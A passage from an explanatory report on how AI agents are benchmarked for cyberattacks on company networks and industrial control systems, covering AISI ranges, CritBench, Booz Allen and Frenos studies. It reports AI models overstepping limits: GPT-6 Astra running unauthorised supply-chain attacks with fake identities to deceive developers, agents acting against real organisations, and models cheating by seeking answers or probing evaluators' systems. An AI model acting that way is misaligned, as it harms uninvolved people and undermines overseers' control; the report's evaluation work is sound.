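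Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic they are. The firm acknowledges that it measures only coarsely how errors build up over a long operation, and that the benchmark doesn't yet fully cover several agents working together. Covering multiple agents matters more now that OpenAI has run Astra with up to 64 helpers.

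Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* also presents a way to rate how hard a scenario is. Evaluators rate every step for the skills it demands, such as finding flaws, deceiving people and staying hidden, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10 based on how hard humans find them. If a step demands two skills rated *a* and *b*, its score is ln(e^a + e^b − 1), so the harder skill dominates. For example, an exploit rated 3.0 that also needs stealth rated 1.9 scores 3.2. The step scores combine in the same way, and planning can then raise the scenario's score by up to about two points. In a worked example based on a Russian espionage group's methods, no step scores above 3.4 but the full operation scores 5.4. SOLVE+ doesn't include knowledge of an industrial process among its six skills, so an operation whose only hard part was working out which breaker to open could get a low rating.

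*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark from Fudan University, tested six combinations of model and scaffold on 110 flaws in web applications and on eight simulated networks with 156 computers in total. Only 43 of these computers are on a useful route for an attacker. Some networks have antivirus software, decoy machines (honeypots), or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

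GPT-5.5 did best, finding and exploiting 16.1% of the web flaws and completing 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With detailed hints about the weaknesses, it reached 33.0% and 46.3%. Agents wasted effort on computers that had no weakness. In one failed attack, they broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have taken them further. They could get around antivirus software by altering a blocked program, but they kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs, so a real security team might have caught them.

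GPT-5.5 mostly succeeded or failed at the same network tasks each time, though luck played some part. It averaged 31.7% across attempts, and its score rises to 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds. That second score would have stayed at 31.7% if the model had always solved the same tasks, and would have been about 68% if every task had been equally likely to succeed on each attempt. In one run, it failed to break into a computer with a standard tool, and in another it wrote its own exploit and got in.

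AgentCyberRange dates from June 2026, and GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models. When the Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, they combined what they had learned from different systems, which is close to what GPT-5.5 failed to do with the wiki.

### How a scaffold upset a ranking

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consulting firm Booz Allen, introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks models by how well they attack. The firm tested nine American and nine Chinese models. The index is the average of two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for how far a model gets in an intrusion, from scouting to full control of a Windows network. The firm based the intrusion scores on the network's records because a model's output about its success might be wrong. Claude Mythos came first with 80, ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49.

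Each model had an attacker's computer and entered commands one at a time, with no scaffold. Most stalled just short of a full takeover, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th. But when Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, a scaffold built for hacking, the model rivalled Mythos. The harness helped it recover from failures and build on earlier steps.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. That is probably an exaggeration, because Booz Allen gives no index score for Sonnet with the harness, and half of the index is for finding flaws, where Sonnet scored zero. If the harness raised only the intrusion score, from 27 to Mythos's 86, the index would be 43 and Sonnet would come fourth. A jump of 11 places is still large, so a low rank in the table is weak evidence of what a competent attacker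 could do with that model.

### Planted flaws and a genuine one

Booz Allen tested how well American and Chinese AI models could find flaws in two programs. Both groups did almost perfectly on the first, a small program in which the testers had planted a flaw. Nearly all the models failed on the second, a large software library that is in real use and had a real, previously unreported flaw.

The size of the library explains some of this, because a model had to read a large volume of machine code to find the right place. But one leading model analysed the vulnerable component correctly and still dismissed it as safe. A real flaw may have survived for years because it looks harmless even to experts, so it can be harder to recognise than a planted one. The comparison can't separate the effect of the library's size from that of the flaw's subtlety, because the real flaw was both harder to locate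 and subtler than the planted one.

Booz Allen's account of the results is also muddled. It reports that all nine frontier models it tested scored zero on the genuine flaw, but also that Anthropic's frontier models spotted the flaw and Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zeros refer to the scoring and not to every attempt. Alternatively, the nine may not have included Anthropic's best models. Eight of the 18 models also have an overall flaw-finding score of zero, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect results on the planted flaw.

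The gap has narrowed for the strongest models. In both OpenAI's and Irregular's tests, Astra, which wasn't in the September index, found previously unknown flaws. When Booz Allen (2026) updated the index on 28 October, Claude Opus 5 took first place with the highest score yet for finding flaws, and it gained full control of the test network in every attempt.

The index can also mix ability with willingness. In the update, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks, so their results don't show how well they could have done. AISI avoids this problem on Zero Energy by disabling safeguards. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the threat, since it published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks.

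| Test | What the model attacks | Defences | Best result cited here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network with planted weaknesses | None | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | Automated endpoint protection | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs |
| CyScenarioBench | New networks modelled on real incidents | Reactive monitoring tools | GPT-6 Astra: 59% average success |
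| AgentCyberRange | Web applications and eight company networks | Antivirus, honeypots and a simulated defender on some networks | GPT-5.5: 31.7% of network tasks |
| Cyber Weapon Index | Windows network and compiled software | Described as defended; sensors record the attack | Claude Opus 5: full control in every attempt |

### What a bigger budget buys

A token cap limits how many wrong turns an agent can recover from. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) studies how scores change as the token budget grows. Its data include 71 capture-the-flag tasks capped at 50 million tokens and The Last Ones capped at 100 million. The models could keep trying until they ran out of tokens or the software notified them that they had succeeded. This feedback is less artificial in hacking than in an exam, because an intruder can usually tell whether a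 password worked.

Larger token budgets substantially improved the cyber scores, and newer models generally got further with large budgets than older ones did. A test with a low cap can therefore understate a new model's abilities more than an old one's and make progress look slower than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million cap in AISI's time-horizon tests.

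Time limits may also explain some of the low scores on AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues stopped each task after two hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of results against budget, which indicates both what a well-funded group could do with a high budget and what almost anyone could do with a low one. Money may not be much of a barrier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify.

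AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per run, although it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Users can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and developers can't monitor what users do with the models or withdraw them after release. If the gap stays the same, defenders will have only a few months after a closed model achieves an impressive result before an open-weight model achieves a similar one.

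### Staying within permitted targets

A utility that uses an AI agent to test its office network needs the agent to stay within that network, unlike the consultants in Duggan's example, who strayed outside it and cut off the gas. The Last Ones doesn't deduct points if an agent attacks something it shouldn't. Irregular says CyScenarioBench assesses whether models obey constraints, but an average success rate doesn't show how often a model broke them.

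AISI learned about this problem from its own July 2026 test, which compared two ranges using seven models in 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do with their live internet connection. AISI reports that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

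AISI then tested for this behaviour in a simulation, where the agents couldn't harm anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results, published in September. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

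Vague instructions may explain some of this, but not all of it. After AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

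The percentages may not hold outside the simulation. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, and it considers the main limitation that Astra may have detected the simulation. This could have made the percentages too high if the model treated the targets as fake, or too low if it behaved better because it detected a test. Still, the more capable model strayed more often, which a test that recorded only whether it reached its goal would not have shown.

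Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as much better behaved than its predecessor and omitting this finding, which the system card included. OpenAI later amended the card to warn that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Models can also inflate their ordinary scores by going outside the permitted targets. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found GPT-5.6 Sol the most likely to search the internet for solutions. Another model, stuck on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy, which prevents this sort of cheating but also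 means the result can't show whether the models would have stayed within bounds. Testers could report both how many runs reached the goal without leaving the permitted targets and how many runs left them.

### What carries over to a plant

These tests are relevant to infrastructure because many attacks on plants begin in IT systems. The Last Ones and Zero Energy take place on Purdue Levels 4 and 5, the utility's office networks. An intruder who controlled the accounts there could read engineers' emails, copy network diagrams and look for the credentials that vendors use for remote access. Where the control network relies on the office network, the intruder could also do harm without knowing how the plant's equipment works.

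Utilities may also find it harder than other organisations to respond. After the Zero Energy results, Haigh advised fixing flaws within hours and taking offline any old system that its owner can't patch or monitor. An office could do that with some difficulty, but a waterworks often has to wait for a planned outage to fix a flaw, and it can't unplug an old controller that runs its pumps.

These results apply much less to the last stage of an attack. None of the five tests requires a model to command a PLC or predict how a physical process will respond. The Astra models' ability to experiment on unfamiliar systems might help there, but experiments are riskier in a plant. A failed attempt to read a password on Zero Energy wasted only time and tokens, whereas a wrong command to a pump could trip a relay, stop the process and alert the operators.

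AISI has a range focused on OT, called Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview failed to complete in April 2026. The model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so the result doesn't show how well it can attack OT.

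## Benchmarks built for industrial control

A benchmark for OT can avoid the trouble AISI had with Cooling Tower by skipping the office network and giving the model access to the controls from the start. This leaves out the break-in, so a high score means that the model could carry out the later part of an attack if someone else had already broken in.

The scores also measure different abilities. Suppose an intruder wants to cut power to a district by opening a circuit breaker at a substation. A knowledge test checks whether a model can identify the right breaker from the substation's files. A planning test checks whether it can put the steps of the attack in a workable order, and an action test checks whether it can send a command that the equipment carries out. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so readers need to know which ability a headline percentage measures.

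### Substation tasks in CritBench

Keppler and colleagues released CritBench in April 2026. Most of its 81 tasks are based on IEC 61850, an international standard for digital substations, where the devices that protect and switch the power lines communicate over a network. The standard covers both the devices' messages and the files that describe the substation's layout.

Thirty tasks use configuration files from real hardware. A model might have to count the functions in a relay that detect dangerously high currents, or compare several versions of a file and find equipment that someone added without documenting it. Another 30 use recorded network traffic. In some of the harder ones, the model has to match a device in one recording to a device in another. These 60 tasks mostly test knowledge, and the scoring program compares the model's answer with the correct one.

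The remaining 21 tasks use a live device, which is a controller simulated in software that responds to genuine protocol messages. Some tasks only require the model to collect information, while others require it to change something, such as opening a breaker, altering the current at which a relay reacts, or faking a measurement. When the model stops, the scoring program checks the device's logical state, meaning the values the software holds for things like breaker positions. Some tasks combine a written answer with a state check and give partial credit.

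Keppler and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and two open-weight models, each with and without the team's purpose-built substation tools. The table below shows the success rate with ordinary tools before each arrow and the rate with the substation tools after it.

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device | All 81 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% | 82.5% → 95.1% |
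| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% | 69.8% → 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% | 67.9% → 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% | 69.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% | 36.3% → 56.5% |

GPT-5.1 did best overall, and its biggest gain was on the live tasks, where it rose from 60.1% to 98.1%. Qwen3.5 better illustrates the difference between knowledge and action. With ordinary tools, it scored 80.5% on the files and 90.0% on the traffic, but only 25.5% on the live device. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, was far worse than Qwen3.5 at reading the substation files and traffic but did better on the live tasks.

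### What the purpose-built tools changed

The team's tools are ready-made functions for tasks such as reading or writing a value on a device, so the models don't have to construct the protocol messages themselves. Without these tools, the models relied almost entirely on the command line and often had to guess commands.

Keppler and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to manipulate live systems, but GPT-5.1 scored 98.1% on the live tasks with purpose-built tools. In the abstract, they limit the claim to models "without specialized tools", which fits the results table. In the discussion, they drop that condition and report low accuracy on the most harmful tasks, such as disabling a relay's protection or faking a measurement. This can't describe GPT-5.1 with the purpose-built tools, because it lost, on average, less than half a task's worth of credit across all 21 live tasks. The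 description presumably applies to the weaker models and to the runs with ordinary tools.

The 60.1% score may also overstate GPT-5.1's ability to alter the device with ordinary tools. About half of the ten live tasks described in the paper's appendix only require gathering information, so a model could get a middling score while changing very little on the device.

The 98.1% score is the better guide to what a skilled group could do, since it could write similar tools. For an attacker who simply points a general-purpose agent at a substation, 60.1% is closer. The gap has probably narrowed since, because the Astra models built their own tools on Zero Energy unprompted.

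The paper also gives different overall accuracy figures in different places. The text and a chart list GPT-5.1 at 86.4%, but the table lists it at 82.5% with ordinary tools and 95.1% with the purpose-built ones. Keppler and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the version they published at a conference in June still contains both sets of figures. The 86.4% is probably a weighted average. Counting ordinary-tool runs twice and purpose-built-tool runs once gives (2 × 82.5 + 95.1) / 3 = 86.7% for GPT-5.1. The same weighting comes within 0.3 percentage points of the published overall figure for all five models, so coincidence is unlikely. The 86.4% figure therefore probably doesn't describe GPT-5.1's accuracy under any one set of conditions.

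The blend doesn't account for the paper's headline scores of 58.1% without the special tools and 77.8% with them. The totals in the table, averaged over the five models, are 65.3% and 83.4%. The improvement is 18 to 20 points either way, so it is safe to conclude that the tools help a great deal, but the exact scores are less certain.

All five models date from before mid-2026, and GPT-5.1 is well behind GPT-6 Astra. CritBench may have little room left to measure newer models, at least with the purpose-built tools, because GPT-5.1 already scored close to full marks on the live tasks. The tasks are also short. GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds and cost three cents, while successful runs on Zero Energy took hours. CritBench tests single steps or short sequences, and a model that completes each step reliably could still fail at a long operation. If an agent completes each step 90% of the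 time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a ten-step plan only about 35% of the time.

### Why an open breaker in software is not a blackout

When a model opens a breaker in CritBench, it only changes a value in a program. Opening a breaker in a real grid might cause a blackout, or it might have no noticeable effect, for instance because electricity can reach the same customers along another line. CritBench doesn't simulate a grid, so it can't distinguish these cases.

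The simulated device is also more uniform than real ones. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers' protective relays run proprietary software that may behave differently from the open-source code in the benchmark. They plan to connect some tasks to real hardware and to include equipment from more vendors.

The live tasks also specify what to change, and the example instructions in the paper include the device's network address and permission to read and write its values. The 98.1% action score therefore measures only how well a model sends commands. A real intruder would have to get that access and, as Thapa and colleagues argue, know the plant well enough to choose a damaging change. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group which US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has been attacking PLCs in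 American water and energy systems with the vendors' own configuration software, without using any exploit. If intruders can already send commands that easily, an AI that is good at sending them adds less than one that understands the process behind the controller.

### Attack plans in the Frenos study

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on power and water systems. Axios covered it in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), and other outlets followed. The word "hacking" overstates what the models did, because Frenos did not test whether they could carry out an attack.

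Frenos tested ten models and hasn't named any of them. Six were frontier models, two were American open-weight models and two were foreign open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The result that made the news comes from the 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

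Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the most detailed account of the method. The researchers told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal, and the model had to link these into a coherent sequence. A plan counted as workable if it would have reached the goal in a simulation. The three best models produced workable plans in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts.

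"Workable" therefore means that a plan succeeded under the simulator's rules, without facing any obstacles the simulator left out. It is also unclear how Frenos checked each plan, since there were more than four times as many plans as simulated runs. One run may have covered several plans, or the researchers may have simulated only some of the plans.

The supplied information made the task much easier than planning a real attack. An attacker normally has to discover what equipment a plant has and which actions are possible, but Frenos's models chose from options the researchers had prepared. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes trials on physical equipment in which Booz Allen gave its models only the boundaries of the network. Frenos acknowledges that it didn't demonstrate an autonomous attack on real OT.

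Some of the models' plans left out a necessary step, and others assumed access rights that the attacker didn't have. These are errors about the state of the network at a given moment, similar to the difficulty CritBench's models had in keeping track of a live device. A competent person could catch many of them, so a skilled attacker might get more out of these plans than a novice would. Frenos didn't test that, and because it compared the models only with each other, its study doesn't measure uplift.

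Frenos distinguishes coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model produced a workable plan at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that worked. An attacker who can check plans before using them needs only coverage, because they can discard the bad ones. Consistency matters more when an attacker gets only one try. The figures of around 90% measure consistency, the stricter of the two.

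Scores drop sharply below the top three, with the other frontier models at 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. (Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) describes only the three low scorers as frontier models, but Key4biz lists six frontier models and gives a score for each.) It would be odd for planning ability to vary so much among the leading models, with no scores between 36% and 89%. Frenos may have counted refusals as failures, which would mix ability with willingness, as in Booz Allen's index. Outsiders can't repeat the test to find out because the models are anonymous.

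Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for simulated penetration testing of OT, according to a company announcement on CIO Influence. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A study that finds AI can plan attacks on plants is good advertising for a product that looks for such attack routes before attackers do. The 90% figure is still plausible for strong models that have all the relevant information in front of them, but the evidence would be much stronger if Frenos named the models and let someone else run the simulator.

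Having the model carry out its plans is a more direct way to test whether good plans turn into successful attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* does this in scenarios that include a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

### An AI agent in a contest for people

Dragos, an OT security company, held a 48-hour capture-the-flag contest in October 2025 with more than 1,000 teams. One entrant was CAI, an AI agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth. CAI's developers wrote the paper, but they took the scores from the official leaderboard.

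CAI led the contest between the seventh and eighth hours and solved its last challenge after about 20 hours. The developers stopped it at 24 hours, partly because they had planned to and partly because they expected little from continuing. It had two challenges left, one that no team solved and one that only the top three teams solved, so it probably would have solved at most one more if it had kept running.

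CAI's developers emphasise its speed. It reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours, and they calculate that it scored 37% faster up to that point than the average of the five teams that eventually beat it. But that average includes a team that took more than 20 hours. The fastest human team needed 5.59 hours, about ten minutes longer than CAI. CAI's speed is still impressive, because it kept pace with the best of 1,000 teams.

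CAI also had help from people, who fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and occasionally guided it. The developers had it take every available hint. The contest deducts points for hints, but the scores in their paper leave out those deductions. They describe the agent as semi-autonomous, which seems fair.

One 400-point challenge shows how the contest can make a program look more capable than it is. Contestants received a suspicious file with instructions not to run it, and a hint contained a pun on "string", the programming term for a piece of text. CAI followed the hint by searching the file for text that looked like a flag, and found the answer within about half a minute. The official solving time was over six minutes because the agent kept checking and a person then had to submit the answer.

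The organisers designed the challenges for people, and the points presumably reflect how hard people find them. Some of that difficulty comes from reading large files, remembering obscure formats and staying alert for two days, none of which is very hard for a program. A high rank shows that an agent can compete with skilled people on this kind of work, but not that it has the same range of skills.

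Most of the work was investigation. Of the 32 challenges CAI solved, eight involved forensic analysis, five involved recorded industrial network traffic, and four were trivia questions. A company recovering from an attack would need many of these skills, and an attacker could use some of them too, especially figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. But the result measures knowledge more than the ability to act. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that contest puzzles have known solutions, while a real investigator may be looking at a false alarm. The puzzles also don't change while people work on them, and wrong answers cause no harm.

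CAIBench, a large collection of security tests from the same team's earlier work, found success rates of about 70% on knowledge questions but only 20 to 40% on scenarios with several steps and an opponent. Those figures are old, and newer models have surely improved on both, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a contest result as a forecast of what an agent would do in a plant.

The developers also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on some of the challenges, using the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. It refused several tasks that CAI completed, such as analysing malicious software. The developers present this as an advantage of their specialised product. It is an advantage for a defender who needs to act quickly, but it is weak evidence of which tool is more capable.

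### Why availability belongs in the score

Infobae notes that even an unsuccessful attack could interrupt a plant's operations, and the testers in Duggan's examples caused harm unintentionally. A benchmark that records only whether the model reached its goal would score such an attempt as a failure without recording the harm.

CritBench, as Keppler and colleagues describe it, checks the final answer and the final state of the device. An agent that briefly opened several wrong breakers before finding the right one might well get the same score as one that went straight to it. Such errors matter whether AI is used for attack or defense. An unskilled attacker with a clumsy agent could cause an outage even if the intended attack failed, and a utility that uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses needs to know whether the agent will stop the pumps while it looks.

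In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small Stanford University project from 2026, Ho gave four models 30 minutes each to test a simulated water treatment plant and another 30 minutes to test a business website. The models received rules of engagement and had to report the weaknesses they found. Ho scored the reports against a list of known weaknesses, ten of them in the water plant, and scored safety separately.

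Ho measured availability with a program that checked every 20 seconds whether the system still worked for an ordinary user. For the water plant, the program also checked whether chemical levels were safe. The availability score is the fraction of checks the system passed. A second safety score, for risk management, falls when the model does something dangerous, such as putting the plant's controls into an unsafe state. Its formula is 1 / (1 + L), where L is a weighted total of the dangerous actions.

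Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, found eight of the ten weaknesses in the water plant. It also made one unsafe change, and the plant passed only 17% of its availability checks. The other three models kept availability at 100% but found just one or two weaknesses each. Ho reports the scores separately because counting only findings would have put Claude Haiku far ahead, while counting only safety would have favoured models that found very few weaknesses.

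This was a course project with one run per model in each scenario, so Claude Haiku might cause the disruption at the water plant every time, or it might have done so by chance. Ho calculated a statistical reliability of 0.87 for the safety scores, but with one run per combination, the calculation can't separate a model's particular trouble with water plants from chance. Ho says that the results aren't a ranking and that the budget ruled out the latest frontier models.

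The website results also suggest that finding more weaknesses does not necessarily mean causing more disruption. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight of the 11 weaknesses there and never affected availability, but it exposed personal records more than 21,000 times, counting repeated views of the same record. An agent can therefore do serious harm while keeping a service running, which is a good argument for more than one safety score.

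The scoring also needs work. The three models that made no unsafe changes at the water plant all scored 0.69 for risk management, although the formula should give 1 if L is zero. Working backwards from the scores gives an L of 0.45 for these models and 0.65 for Claude Haiku. Something the paper doesn't explain raised L for every model, and by more than Claude Haiku's unsafe change did. Ho chose the weights by hand and suggests checking them against human experts' judgement.

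A subtler problem with the availability score is that it depends on when the damage happens. If a model breaks the plant five minutes into a 30-minute run and nobody repairs it, availability is about 17%. The same mistake after 25 minutes gives 83%, though the public would be no better off. Testers could instead keep the simulation running after the model stops and record whether the plant recovers and how long it takes. That would also make the measure useful for tests of attackers, where any outage should count as harm, even if it wasn't the one the attacker wanted.

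## Trials in simulated plants and on physical equipment

CritBench connects a model directly to a device, and Frenos gave its models a list of possible actions. A few trials start earlier in an attack, with access to part of a network, and run until a simulated process changes or a real machine moves. These are the closest public tests of whether an AI attacker can get from computers to equipment, and several come with striking claims about speed.

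### From network access to a moving arm

Cooling Tower, AISI's OT range, is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. As in The Last Ones, the model already has access at the start and faces no defenders. In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run, but the model never completed the attack because it got stuck in the IT part. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) had completed it in 3 of 10 runs.

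So the April failure was a poor guide to what the model could do with industrial controls, at least on this range. It is still unclear which part was harder for the model, because AISI doesn't report where the other seven runs stopped. The improvement came without a new release, so a published score can be out of date before a model's successor appears.

Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the model succeeds. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for small samples, runs from about 11% to 60%. That range corresponds to an average of about nine attempts per success at the low end and fewer than two at the high end.

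The size of the improvement since April is also uncertain, because some of it could be luck. If AISI made ten attempts in April too, a model with a true success rate of 11% would have failed all of them about 31% of the time, while one with a true rate of 30% would have done so only about 3% of the time.

Booz Allen tested frontier models on real equipment rather than in a simulation like Cooling Tower. In its study, published on 6 October 2026, the models attacked an isolated testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, that resembles a factory. According to Help Net Security, the testbed contains hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, in layered zones like those of a working plant. Booz Allen used two models from leading providers and declined to name them, according to a report in The Register cited by Infocom, a Greek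 technology news site.

The models got much less help than those in the Frenos study. Help Net Security reports that they received only the network's boundaries, while Infocom mentions some general directions. Either way, they had no source code or engineering documents and had to find the equipment themselves. They met all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control, mapped its protection zones and limits of movement, and moved the arm.

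Another test involved the screens operators use to monitor the plant. The model first edited the wrong version of the display. When it saw that nothing had changed, it identified the version the control room was using and took that over. It also found a SCADA gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified, which gave it a route to all of them from a single foothold. The model wrote that it could "make the operator screens lie" while sending commands to the controllers.

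*The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that the model only inferred this ability, and that the test doesn't prove false readings would have deceived a real operator. The article adds that a factory might come through an intrusion with its machines intact and still be unable to ship its goods, because customers could no longer trust the temperatures and inspection results recorded during it. A water utility could have the same problem with its records of chlorine levels.

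One model noticed odd network traffic from a protective relay and worked out how it might use this to interfere with the device. It flagged the relay as critical to safety, but Infocom reports that the rules required models to point out such risks, so the model wasn't necessarily being cautious.

These results weaken the argument that a lack of OT knowledge will stop an AI attacker, since the models learned much of what they needed by exploring. But moving an arm or taking over a screen takes less understanding than working out which change to a treatment process would do the most harm. Neither article describes a test in which a model had to predict how a continuous process would respond.

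The eight-out-of-eight result is also less conclusive than it sounds, because Help Net Security and Infocom don't give the number of attempts at each objective. In Frenos's terms, the result shows coverage but not consistency.

### Sixteen minutes and three hours

In one of Booz Allen's tests, a model breached the outer defences and was operating in the control zone little more than 16 minutes later. Help Net Security concludes that human defenders would have almost no time to intervene. That would be true of most plants if attacks were usually this fast. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) describes a survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It found that defenders had detected only 41% of industrial cyber incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years.

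But 16 minutes is the time of a single run, quite possibly one of the fastest. AISI's medians for Zero Energy, 15.4 and 42.6 hours, better indicate how long a successful attack usually takes on that range. The large difference in times between the two trials probably reflects their targets more than their models. On Booz Allen's testbed, the models could often use default passwords and the devices' own protocols, while the builders of Zero Energy had tried to remove easy ways in.

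It is also hard to tell how much of the 16 minutes was the model's own work. Help Net Security reports that the models paused for a person's approval before anything physical happened, and Infocom reports that they also needed approval before every exploit. The person could have helped the model by rejecting a bad exploit, or made it look slower by taking a long time to answer. Neither article says whether the clock kept running during these pauses.

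The most important omission is a human comparison. Help Net Security writes that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists and days. This may well be right, but it is an estimate, because neither article mentions specialists attacking the same testbed. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) reports Booz Allen's finding that intruders in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to get from first access to being able to move into other systems, and that the fastest took seconds. By that standard, 16 minutes is quick but not unheard of. However, the two figures cover different networks and different parts of an attack, and some of those intruders may have used AI themselves.

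Booz Allen profits if industrial attacks look fast. Its sales page, *OT Cybersecurity for Business*, advertises more than 500 OT security assessments, and the firm markets its Vellox products as able to match the speed of AI attackers. Eurasia Review notes that the firm also chose the trial's objectives and environment. Booz Allen picked the widely quoted run as well, and nobody has independently repeated the trial. None of this means that the arm didn't move, but the firm itself calls the results preliminary.

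Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, report an even larger time saving on a different task, adversary emulation. This means rebuilding a known attack to check whether a system's defences would stop it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. A defender describes the attack in ordinary language, and ALOHA reconstructs the steps and launches them against the target in an isolated environment. The defender then improves the protections, and ALOHA attacks again.

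Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a summer 2025 trial in which PNNL used Claude Sonnet 4, a model now several generations old, to reconstruct an attack on a simulated water treatment plant. PNNL runs the simulated plant for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps. Reconstructing it took three hours, and PNNL estimates that this would normally take weeks.

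The size of this time saving depends on how PNNL counted the weeks. If a programmer would have needed two working weeks, or 80 hours, ALOHA was about 27 times faster. If the two weeks are counted around the clock, it was 112 times faster. PNNL describes the usual process as programmers sifting through hundreds of tools to reconstruct both the attack and its environment. But PNNL had the simulated plant ready before ALOHA's three hours began, and its researchers had already written some of the tools that Claude used. A fair comparison would include this preparation on both sides or leave it out on both.

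Loc Truong, who led the project, says a small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes. At five minutes each, 100 steps would take a person just over eight hours, so if the estimate of several weeks is right, most of those weeks must go into working out the steps and fixing errors. Claude could fix some errors. For example, when one of the researchers' tools failed, Claude switched to another known technique that served the same purpose.

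The three-hour result is a better guide to how quickly defenders can reconstruct a known attack than to how quickly someone could attack a waterworks. ALOHA started from a description of an attack that someone else had already devised, whereas an attacker with a new target has to discover what will work there. PNNL says a reconstruction can cost tens of thousands of dollars, which may be one reason so few operators test their plants thoroughly. In the SANS survey, only 14% of security leaders reported routine technical tests of their industrial systems, although SANS warns that it surveyed fewer leaders than practitioners.

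### Where equipment and expertise still slow an attack

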